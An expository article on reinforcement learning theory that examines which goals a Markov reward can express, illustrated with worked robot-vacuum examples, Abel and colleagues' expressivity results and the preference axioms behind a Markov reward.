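# Goals that a stationary Markov cumulative reward cannot express, and the formalisms that can

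## The standard reward formulation and its assumptions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, so its designer has to state the goal in numbers. A chess program might get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A robot in a maze might lose a point for every step until it gets out.

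Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal or purpose can be understood as trying to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible, where each reward is a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines this statement phrase by phrase. People still disagree about the hypothesis, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as a reward, a sum and a goal, words whose standard reading is quite narrow.

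### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a,s′) for that transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a robot vacuum has two states, dock and floor. In either state it can stay or move to the other, and its moves always succeed. Staying at the dock gives a reward of 0.5 because the battery charges, and driving out gives −2 because it wakes the dog. Staying on the floor to clean gives 1, and driving back gives 0. The robot starts at the dock and runs forever, with discount factor γ = 0.9.

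A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. In general, it may use the whole history and may involve chance. A stationary policy uses only the current state, in the same way at every step, and a deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same circumstances. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. If the robot leaves at once and stays out, its return is −2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = −2 + 9 = 7. If it never leaves, its return is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

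The value function v(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s onwards. Returns have a useful recursive form, since the return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. For the best achievable values this gives the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ·v(s′)], summing over s′.

The solution for the vacuum is a value of 10 on the floor and 7 at the dock. Driving out is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, while waiting one step first is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8, so the robot should leave the dock immediately.

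### Five assumptions in one line

Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π from the start of the run. The standard objective is to maximise

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summing over t.

The reward in this formula is Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest transition. If a robot should bring coffee to an office but its state omits whether it has picked up the coffee, the reward can't distinguish arriving with coffee from arriving without it. The reward is also stationary, meaning R has no time index. Cleaning at step 3 therefore earns the same reward before discounting as cleaning at step 300, and R alone can't specify a deadline.

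The standard formulation also assumes that rewards are summed. A goal that depends only on the best or worst moment of a run needs a maximum or minimum instead. The discount factor γ is assumed to be constant, so each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, whatever the agent is doing. This factor is part of the goal because it can change which behavior is best. With the same rewards and any γ below 5/6, the vacuum does better to stay docked forever.

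The formula computes each run's return and then takes the expectation over runs, so a guaranteed return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 count as equally good. The reward is also a single number, which matters when a designer has more than one objective.

### Visit counts

J looks like a complicated function of the policy, since changing one action can change everything that comes after it. There is a simpler way to write it. Count how often the policy makes each transition, letting a visit at step t count for γ^t:

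m(s,a,s′) = Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a, s_{t+1} = s′), summing over t.

This is the occupancy measure, or visit counts for short. To bring it into J, write the reward at step t as a sum over all possible transitions of R(s,a,s′) times an indicator, which is 1 if that transition happens at step t and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the indicator is the probability of the transition. R does not depend on t, so it moves outside the sum over time, and what stays inside is m:

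J(π) = Σ R(s,a,s′) · m(s,a,s′), summing over all transitions.

RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* give the same derivation with rewards on state–action pairs. The derivation uses all five assumptions. R must be a function of the transition for the indicator trick to work, and it must be stationary so that it can be moved outside the sum over time. The constant discount gives all visits at step t the same weight, and the sum and the plain average allow the terms to be separated.

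*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the counts always total 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here, so summing them is a quick check on the arithmetic. Some works, such as *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026), multiply the counts by 1−γ so that they total 1 and m is a probability distribution. This rescaling does not change the ranking of policies.

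For the vacuum, the counts look like this:

| Policy | Stay at dock | Drive out | Stay on floor | Drive back | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward per transition* | *0.5* | *−2* | *1* | *0* | |
| Never leave | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave at once, stay out | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Shuttle back and forth | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | −10.53 |
| Flip a coin between the first two | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 6 |

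Only some sets of counts totalling 10 are achievable, because the visits to a state must equal its probability of being the start state plus γ times the visits that lead into it. The counts for the robot that leaves and stays out satisfy this, since the floor gets 0.9 × (1 + 9) = 9. These constraints are linear, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to describe the achievable counts as a convex polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. Maximising J means finding the point of that solid farthest in one direction.

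### What it means to express a task

Whether a reward can express a task depends on what a task is. On the least demanding view, a task is a single policy, and a reward expresses it by making that policy optimal. This is nearly trivial. Pick any stationary deterministic policy, then pay 0 for the action it would take in each state and −1 for every other action, as Skalse and Abate (2024) do in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Following the policy earns 0 and no policy can earn more. Any policy that departs from it in a state it actually reaches earns less. (Departures in unreachable states make no difference to J. If the vacuum never leaves the dock, no reward can settle, through J, what it should do on the floor.)

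But the designer has to know the right policy already, and the reward is then little more than a copy of it. Specifying the best policy also does not determine how the others rank. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not rank walking into the fire against standing still. Skalse and Abate point out that learning algorithms seldom find the optimum in complex environments, so it matters which of the imperfect policies scores higher. That seems right, and it is a good reason to require more from a reward than a correct optimum.

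Abel and colleagues therefore study three richer kinds of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, all the acceptable policies must be optimal and all others worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. The second is a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked and which J must reproduce. The third is a ranking of trajectories of some fixed length, which their returns must reproduce. This lets a designer specify that reaching the goal safely within thirty steps is better than reaching it late.

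Papers differ in which policies the reward must rank, which affects how their results compare. Abel and colleagues rank only deterministic policies, by their value from the start state. Skalse and Abate rank all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, which is a stricter requirement on the reward.

### A test from memory

In any MDP with finitely many states and actions, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, so an agent that remembers more than the current state can't do better. The proof has two parts.

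Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for any policy, however much it remembers, some memoryless policy has exactly the same visit counts. This memoryless policy chooses action a in state s with probability m(s,a)/m(s), where m(s) is the total count for the state. For example, the coin-flipping vacuum in the last row of the table has to remember how the coin fell. At the dock its counts are 5 for staying and 0.5 for leaving, so the matching memoryless policy stays there with probability 10/11 and leaves with probability 1/11 at every step. Both policies have J = 6. Since J depends only on the counts, memory cannot raise the best achievable J.

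The other part is that an optimal policy needs no randomness. Given the best achievable values, a policy can choose in each state a single action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, picking any one of them if several tie. RL Theory shows that looking ahead one step under this policy never lowers the values, and that repeating the lookahead converges to the policy's own value function. This single policy therefore attains the best value from every state. *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2025) contains a version of the proof that the proof assistant Isabelle has checked.

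The theorem gives a quick test for goals that a Markov reward cannot express. If every best policy for a task needs memory, a clock or randomness, then no Markov reward on those states expresses the task, because any such reward would make some stationary deterministic policy optimal as well. "Stay docked for exactly three steps, then go out" fails the test because a vacuum following a stationary deterministic policy leaves on the first step or never. Passing the test doesn't show that a Markov reward can express the task, since many tasks with a good memoryless solution also require a ranking that no such reward can produce.

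### A test from linearity

Two policies with equal visit counts must also tie in any ranking by J, because J is a sum of visit counts weighted by the rewards, and the rewards are the same for every policy. The coin-flipping vacuum goes out in half of its runs and stays docked forever in the rest. The memoryless policy with the same counts has gone out by step 50 in more than 99% of runs. Someone who wants the floor cleaned in every run would not be indifferent between them, but at γ = 0.9 every Markov reward gives them the same J. Laroche and colleagues stress that the equal counts in their theorem do not imply equal distributions of trajectories.

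A mixture's J must also lie between the J values of the policies it mixes. Suppose the designer wants the robot to divide its time about evenly between the dock and the floor. The robot that never leaves spends 10 discounted steps at the dock and 0 on the floor, the one that leaves at once spends 1 and 9, and the coin-flipper spends 5.5 and 4.5. The coin-flipper should therefore rank above the other two, but no reward can rank it there, because its J is the midpoint of theirs under every reward.

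The same reasoning works without any randomness. Abel and colleagues give a task with two states and two actions in which the agent should use each action in exactly one state. For a simple version, let day and night alternate whatever the agent does, and call the actions A and B. Under every policy the day gets a count of 5.26 and the night 4.74. Add the counts of the policy "A by day, B by night" to those of "B by day, A by night" and the total is the same as for "always A" plus "always B". The returns must then balance in the same way:

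J(A, B) + J(B, A) = J(A, A) + J(B, B).

The two wanted policies cannot both beat the two unwanted ones, or the left side would be larger than the right.

More generally, each requirement that π₁ beat π₂ is a linear inequality in the rewards, R·(m(π₁) − m(π₂)) > 0. A task is inexpressible if some of these inequalities can be multiplied by positive numbers and added together to give 0 > 0. If there are finitely many requirements, all strict, and no such combination exists, then some reward satisfies them all, by a standard result on linear inequalities.

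### Adding memory to the state

When a goal fails for lack of memory, the natural repair is to put the memory into the state. State augmentation adds a summary z of the past, together with a rule that updates it from the latest transition:

z_{t+1} = f(z_t, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The reward may now depend on z as well as on the transition. The next z depends only on the current z and the latest transition, so the pair (s, z) is itself a Markov state, and all the theorems above apply to the larger MDP. A stationary policy on these pairs is a policy with memory on the original states.

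For the vacuum that should wait three steps, it is enough to add a counter that stops at 3. The two original states then become at most eight pairs of state and counter value. Waiting exactly three steps is optimal if the reward is −1 for driving out while the counter is below 3, −1 for staying docked once it reaches 3, and 0 otherwise.

In the extreme case, z is the entire history. Bowling and colleagues note that if a function u gives each history h a utility, the reward for a new transition t can be the increase in utility, u(h·t) − u(h). Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run minus that of the empty history. But even the two-state vacuum has over a million possible histories after 20 steps, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward at all. Part of the dispute over the reward hypothesis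 is whether a goal that needs this much memory still counts in its favour. In practice, useful summaries are small and keep only what the goal depends on.

J remains linear even with a larger state, because the summary in the state records what happened within one run and J still averages over runs. The coin-flipping vacuum therefore still scores midway between the two policies it mixes, however much history the state includes.

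## Sets and rankings of policies that no Markov reward produces

Abel and colleagues ask which tasks a designer can turn into a Markov reward. In their setup, Alice has a task in mind and must translate it into a reward for Bob, a learning agent that maximises whatever reward it gets. If a task were by definition a reward function, Alice could trivially always do this, so Abel and colleagues define tasks in terms of behaviour.

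Alice knows the environment completely, including the transition probabilities, the start state and γ. Her task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies (a policy order) or a ranking of fixed-length trajectories (a trajectory order). All policies are stationary and deterministic. For now, a reward expresses a set only if every acceptable policy is optimal and no other policy is (the strict version).

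Their Theorem 4.1 shows that for each of these forms, there is some environment and some task of that form that no Markov reward expresses there. It does not show that every environment has such a task. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the result as holding "for any" finite environment. This is too strong, because if there is only one state, Alice can express any set of acceptable actions by giving a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for the rest. But it is only slightly too strong, as a proof further down shows.

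### A different action in each state

The main counterexample is the day-and-night task, in which the agent should use each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Let J₁₂ be the value of the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, with the other three policies' values labeled the same way. When the transitions don't depend on the action, the visit counts give the balance equation from before, J₁₁ + J₂₂ = J₁₂ + J₂₁. If a reward makes both wanted policies optimal, with value V, the right side equals 2V. Neither J₁₁ nor J₂₂ can exceed V, so both must equal V, and the two unwanted policies are also optimal.

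The example covers all three forms of task. A set of acceptable policies is also a policy order with two tiers, acceptable and unacceptable. The example extends to trajectories through two-step runs, whose returns balance in the same way.

If the transitions depend on the action, the balance equation can fail, but the task is still inexpressible. Suppose first that both states are reachable whatever the agent does. If two policies that choose different actions in both states are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so every combination is optimal. Now suppose that some action keeps the agent in the first state forever. A policy that takes this action there has the same value whatever it chooses in the second state, so a wanted policy ties with an unwanted one. Alice therefore could not express the task even if she could choose the transition probabilities or γ along with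 the reward, as Abel and colleagues point out.

### Always the same direction

A more natural task of this kind is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. Skalse and Abate explain why no Markov reward makes exactly these four optimal by describing which sets of policies can be the optimal ones. Leaving aside states that a policy never reaches, each state must have a list of allowed actions, and the set must contain every policy that chooses only from these lists. Here all four directions must be allowed in every cell, so a policy that goes left in one cell and up in the next would also be optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, since always playing rock would be just as good.

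In a blog post about their paper, Abel and colleagues use a robot that starts in the corner of a grid with an obstacle in the middle and should go all the way around it, in either direction. Any Markov reward that makes both routes optimal also makes it optimal to step clockwise and then back, forever. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, but the state includes only its position. If the state also included the direction of travel, a reward could penalise every move that fails to continue that way. In a shorter version of the paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using their algorithms to detect when the state leaves out something the task needs.

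### A state the agent never reaches

Another of their counterexamples is much less troubling. Suppose action 2 keeps the agent in the start state, so it never reaches the other state. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the start state and would take action 1 in the other. A policy that takes action 2 in both states has the same visit counts, so the two policies tie under every reward.

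A reward on longer histories could not distinguish the two policies either, because they produce the same history. The problem is that the task is defined by what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Silviu Pitis's axioms for rewards exclude preferences like this one. Bowling and colleagues take the example as a reason to doubt that goals should be defined by behaviour at all. They argue that if the goal already specifies the policy, the agent has little left to compute. That objection is fair for this example, but it doesn't apply as well to the robot on the grid, because going around in one direction is behaviour that actually occurs and that a designer could easily want.

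### Equal values, or just better ones

The looser version, in which acceptable policies only have to score higher than unacceptable ones, lets Alice express more. Suppose she accepts every policy except taking action 2 in both states. Under the strict version, J₁₁, J₁₂ and J₂₁ must all equal the optimal value V, but the balance equation then makes J₂₂ equal V too, so no reward works. Under the looser version, Alice can give a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. If day and night alternate and γ = 0.9, the three acceptable policies score 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable one scores 0.

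Abel and colleagues treat the strict version as standard because it is a special case of a policy order. The looser version seems closer to what most designers need, but it gives Bob a reason to prefer action 1 everywhere, even if Alice doesn't care which acceptable policy Bob follows. A Markov reward can't express the day-and-night task under either version, because the balance equation rules out even the looser one.

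### An algorithm that finds the reward

For all three forms of task, an efficient algorithm either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Each task places linear inequalities on the rewards, and the algorithm solves them with linear programming, which can handle large systems.

For a set of acceptable policies, comparing each one with every unacceptable policy would take far too long, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Abel and colleagues compare them only with the "fringe", meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. The steps are:

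1. Compute the visit counts of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same J, and every fringe policy to have a J lower by at least ε.
3. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. (The rewards need a cap, say between −1 and 1, since doubling a reward that works also doubles ε.)
4. If the largest ε is positive, return those rewards. Otherwise no reward expresses the task.

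On the day-and-night task, the fringe consists of the two unwanted policies. The sum of their values must be at least 2ε lower than the sum for the wanted policies, but the two sums are equal by the balance equation. So ε can't be positive, and the algorithm reports that no reward expresses the task.

The fringe is enough because of a standard fact about MDPs. Starting from any policy, one can reach any policy that is optimal in every state by changing the action in one state at a time, without J ever falling. Such an optimal policy must be acceptable, because otherwise a path to it from an acceptable policy would leave the acceptable set through the fringe, where J is lower. A path from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one must therefore pass through the fringe before it enters the acceptable set. So the unacceptable policy is worth no more than some fringe policy, and therefore less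 than every acceptable one.

A similar argument shows that Abel and Ho's "for any" is nearly right. Take an environment with at least two states and two actions. If some policy never visits some state, the set containing only that policy is inexpressible, because changing its action in the unvisited state gives an unacceptable policy that ties with it. If every policy visits every state, let the acceptable set consist of two policies that differ in exactly two states. If either were not optimal, changing its action in some state would give a better policy that is unacceptable. So both must be optimal, but then the two policies that mix their actions in those two states are also optimal, although they are unacceptable. Every set is expressible only in environments with a single state or a single action, even under the looser version.

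With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but the fringe of a given policy contains only the 8 that differ from it in exactly one state. The paper's bound on the fringe, the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies, omits the number of states, but the algorithm is still efficient with the right count. Policy orders and trajectory orders need no fringe, since each comparison in the order becomes one constraint. Efficient here means that the running time is polynomial in the length of the task as Alice writes it down. Ten states and four actions give over a million deterministic policies, so a complete ranking would be impractically long.

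The algorithm must also be free to use any real numbers as rewards. If Alice may only use a fixed, finite list of values, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Abel and colleagues prove this for rewards of 0 and 1 by encoding a logic puzzle as a policy order. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that at least one condition holds in each group of three.

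In the encoding, the agent makes a single choice and reaches a final state. Ranking one sure outcome above another forces their rewards to be 1 and 0. Each variable gets a "true" state and a "false" state, and an action that leads to each with probability 1/2. Ranking that action strictly between the two sure outcomes forces exactly one of its states to have reward 1. Each clause becomes an action that leads to three of these states with equal probability, and ranking it above the sure 0 forces at least one of the three to have reward 1. Clauses made of negated variables work similarly. Any reward that satisfies the whole ranking therefore gives an assignment of the variables that satisfies every clause.

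### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on each. By default, each set contained two policies. The default environment had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and a fixed, randomly chosen transition function. They then varied the number of states, the number of actions, γ, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

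In nearly every setting some tasks were inexpressible, and the looser version was clearly easier to satisfy than the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew and as the policies in them differed more. The second trend is expected in theory, because if two acceptable policies visit every state and disagree in k of them, making both optimal makes all 2^k combinations of their choices in those states optimal.

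The authors warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. A random set of policies is also not much like a task anyone would want done, so the fractions are weak evidence of how often real designers run into this problem. The fractions do show that the failures aren't confined to a few carefully built examples.

A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm designed. It used a four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped with probability 0.35, moving at right angles to its chosen direction. The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies. In cells next to the fire, they chose a move at right angles to the useful direction and relied on slipping to make progress. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. The experiment compared the designed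 reward with the usual one of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, over 50 runs of 250 ten-step episodes.

The agent quickly learned an acceptable policy with the designed reward, but ended up slightly further from the acceptable set with the usual reward. This is not surprising, because the score measured closeness to the same policies that were used to design the reward. According to the paper, the two rewards convey different objectives. The experiment does show that an ordinary learner can use the algorithm's output, at least on a small grid.

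### One reward for several environments

So far Alice has known which environment Bob will face. If there are several possible environments with the same states and actions, she can combine their constraints into one linear program, which finds a single reward that works in all of them if one exists. Such a reward may not exist, even when the task is expressible in each environment separately (Theorem 4.7).

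The proof uses two environments in which the agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability. In the first, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch sides". In the second, the meanings are reversed. Alice wants action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. In the first environment, this policy takes the agent to the left and keeps it there, so she can give a reward of 1 for being on the left and −1 for being on the right. In the second, it takes the agent to the right and keeps it there, so she needs the opposite reward, and no single reward for being in a state works in both.

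The example works only if the reward ignores the action. If Alice can reward actions, she can give a reward of −1 for every wrong one, and that works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards, and one is easy to build for policy orders. Suppose "always A" should rank first, "always B" last, and the two mixed policies should tie in between. Let X be how much more reward A earns than B by day, and Y the same difference by night. If day and night alternate, the tie requires 5.26X = 4.74Y. If a fair coin decides after each step whether day or night comes next, the visit counts are 5.5 and 4.5, and the tie requires 5.5X = 4.5Y. A reward can easily meet either condition alone, but meeting both requires X and Y to be 0, which makes all four policies tie.

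A reward that expresses a task exactly may do so only in the environment it was designed for. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which people often use because they don't know the environment in advance. The problem is worse for goals about what an environment makes possible, such as always being able to return to the start.

### Several rewards with thresholds

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) lets Alice choose several rewards instead of one, each with a minimum that an acceptable policy must reach. The paper treats each policy's visit counts as a point in space, so a reward with a threshold is a flat boundary with the policies that pass on one side.

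A single reward can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when their convex hulls don't meet. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them, so it includes every average of them. This is the looser version of expressing a set, since acceptable policies only have to score higher than the unacceptable ones. In the day-and-night task, the midpoint between the two wanted policies is also the midpoint between the two unwanted ones, so the hulls meet and no single reward can separate them. Miura links such failures to the independence axiom of decision theory.

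Several rewards, each with a threshold, can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if no unacceptable policy's visit counts lie in the convex hull of the acceptable policies' visit counts. Each deterministic policy is a corner of the solid of achievable visit counts, and a corner is never an average of other points in the solid. Several rewards with thresholds can therefore express any set of deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. The example with the unreachable state fails this condition. The day-and-night task needs only two rewards. The first gives 1 for each use of action B and must total at least 2, while the second gives −1 for each use and must total at least −8. The two wanted policies have discounted counts of 4.74 and 5.26 for B, so both meet both thresholds. "Always A" fails because it scores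 0 on the first reward, and "always B" fails because it scores −10 on the second.

Abel and Ho likewise list constrained objectives among the formalisms that can express more than a Markov reward can. But Miura's result concerns only the policies that Alice has listed as acceptable or unacceptable. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between A and B uses B 5 times on the same count, so it passes both thresholds. Its visit counts lie exactly halfway between those of the two wanted policies, so it passes any thresholds that both of them pass.

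## The preference axioms equivalent to a Markov reward

Abel and colleagues fix an environment and ask which tasks a reward can express there. Bowling and colleagues instead describe a goal without specifying the environment, as a preference between lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories. A history is a sequence of the agent's observations and actions, and a transition is one observation and the action that follows it.

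An environment and a policy produce a lottery over histories of each length. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, its lottery is at least as good at every length. A Markov reward can represent such preferences only if they satisfy certain axioms, four of which are much older than reinforcement learning.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of some number. Suppose the robot vacuum's day can end with a clean floor, a half-clean floor or a broken vase, in that order of preference. The four axioms are:

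1. Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries, though the verdict may be a tie. Someone with no view at all on how a broken vase compares with a frightened dog violates this.
2. Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
3. Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better. A clean floor beats a half-clean one, so a 90% chance of a clean floor must beat a 90% chance of a half-clean one if the other 10% is a broken vase in both cases.
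4. Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on histories such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. The break-even gambles from the fourth axiom determine u once a zero point and a unit are chosen, and only those two choices are arbitrary. For example, suppose a clean floor has a utility of 1 and a broken vase has a utility of 0. If the designer is indifferent between a half-clean floor and a gamble with a 70% chance of a clean floor and a 30% chance of a broken vase, the half-clean floor has a utility of 0.7.

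People reject some of these axioms. Constrained objectives can violate independence. A designer who wouldn't accept even the smallest risk to the vase for a cleaner floor violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that without continuity, the reward becomes a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order of priority.

The four axioms already guarantee the utility function u that defines the history-dependent reward described earlier, r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h). *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) states that, for runs of a fixed length, some reward on histories expresses a set of preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy the four axioms.

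They also show that a goal can have optimal policies even when no such reward expresses it. In one of their examples, every safe plan ranks above every plan with some chance of disaster, and risky plans are ranked only by their probability of disaster. If one safe plan is better than another, mixing a 10% chance of disaster into both makes them tie, which violates independence. An optimal policy still exists because mixing never reverses a preference.

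The four axioms do not guarantee that the reward is Markov. In the day-and-night task, a designer could give a utility of 1 to every two-step history that uses each action once, and 0 to all other histories. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, but no Markov reward expresses the task, so a fifth axiom is needed to exclude them.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Write t·L for the lottery L with transition t placed in front of every history in it. With a Markov reward, t earns the same amount whatever comes next, and then the discount shrinks everything after it. So putting t in front of two lotteries should multiply the difference between them by some factor γ(t):

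u(t·L) − u(t·M) = γ(t) · [u(L) − u(M)].

This is a statement about utilities, but Bowling and colleagues turn it into one about preferences. Moving the negative terms across gives u(t·L) + γ(t)·u(M) = u(t·M) + γ(t)·u(L). After division by 1 + γ(t), each side is the expected utility of a lottery, so the designer must be indifferent between the two:

1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·L) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · M ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·M) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · L.

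This axiom, called Temporal γ-Indifference, is easiest to understand when γ(t) = 1. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the vacuum cleans the kitchen or gets stuck under the sofa, and in one case it must first wait a step at the dock. The axiom requires the designer not to care which case includes the wait. The vacuum waits with probability 1/2 either way, and delay alone does not make an outcome count for less.

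An impatient designer would rather delay getting stuck than delay the cleaning, so the coin has to be weighted to compensate. If γ(t) = 1/2, a 2/3 chance of cleaning after a wait, with a 1/3 chance of getting stuck at once, is as good as a 1/3 chance of cleaning at once, with a 2/3 chance of getting stuck after a wait.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

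u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where the empty history has a utility of 0. The proof is short. Let M be the empty history and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. The indifference then becomes u(t·L) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(L), which is the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, u(t·h) − γ(t)·u(h) is the same for every h, and that is the axiom again.

We can recover both the reward and the discount from the designer's preferences. The reward for a transition t is u(t), the utility of t happening once. The discount is γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1 whenever u(t) is not 0, where u(t·t) is the utility of t happening twice. If one step of charging is worth 1 and two steps are worth 1.9, the discount is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm along these lines, which finds the utilities by searching for break-even gambles.

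The axioms cover all histories, including those that are impossible in a given environment. This makes them demanding, but the resulting reward is correct in every environment, unlike many of the rewards that Abel and colleagues' algorithm designs. A preference that violates the axioms may still be expressible in a particular environment if the histories that cause the violation never occur there. Shakerinava and colleagues similarly note that a simpler reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

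### The discount need not be constant

The theorem allows γ(t) to differ from one transition to the next, so it does not give the standard objective J. Even ordinary episodic tasks use a varying discount, which is 0 on the final transition and positive before it. A constant discount requires Temporal γ-Indifference to hold with the same γ for every transition, as Shakerinava and colleagues assume in one of their theorems. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a similar axiom called Fixed Discount Indifference.

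A constant discount excludes preferences that seem perfectly reasonable. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The designer assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
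| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Start in the middle, jump down at once | 80 |
| Start in the middle, stay one step, then jump down | 70 |
| Start high, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start high, stay one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

With a constant γ, the reward for a step on the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, because taking that step before a plan worth 80 gives a plan worth 70. Similarly, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The first reward is larger by 10(1−γ), so staying in the middle forever would be better than staying high forever. But the designer assigns a utility of 50 to staying high forever and 0 to staying in the middle forever. Changing the unit or the zero point of the utilities doesn't remove the contradiction.

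A variable discount solves the problem. If a step on the high path earns 25 with a discount of 0.5, staying there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying for one step and then jumping down is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. A step on the middle path can earn 0 with a discount of 0.875.

Pitis proves that for any constant γ below 1, some reward gives the correct optimal policy and values. Only its ranking of suboptimal policies is wrong. This is a serious defect if the agent never finds an optimal policy, and Pitis thinks every general-purpose agent may never find one.

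### Memorylessness, and multipliers above 1

A simpler axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) call memorylessness in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, leads to almost the same formula. It says that if two lotteries start from the same state, putting the same past in front of both doesn't change which is better. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, so u(t·L) = m(t)u(L) + r(t), where m(t) is positive and r(t) is the reward.

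This argument does not require m(t) to be below 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. But strict memorylessness does not allow γ(t) = 0, which makes everything after t irrelevant. The version of memorylessness in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* makes an exception for this case, so that an event can end the task.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum, where the multiplier is 1 everywhere. Additivity lets one past replace another even when the lotteries that follow are only parts of larger gambles, with the rest of each gamble held fixed. A designer can still imitate a constant discount by changing the environment. If the run has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the expected undiscounted sum equals the discounted sum with γ = 0.9.

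An even stronger axiom covers goals where only the result matters, as in chess but not in gymnastics. Under this axiom, the utility of a trajectory is the value of its last state minus the value of its first.

Pitis had already derived a similar formula in a different way in 2019, from seven axioms about prospects. A prospect consists of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Four of the axioms are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in a slightly different form. The fifth makes actions irrelevant if the agent never gets to take them. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans for tomorrow the same way before and after it takes today's action. The seventh requires the far future to matter less and less, so that as n grows, the utility of following a policy for n steps and then switching approaches the utility of never switching.

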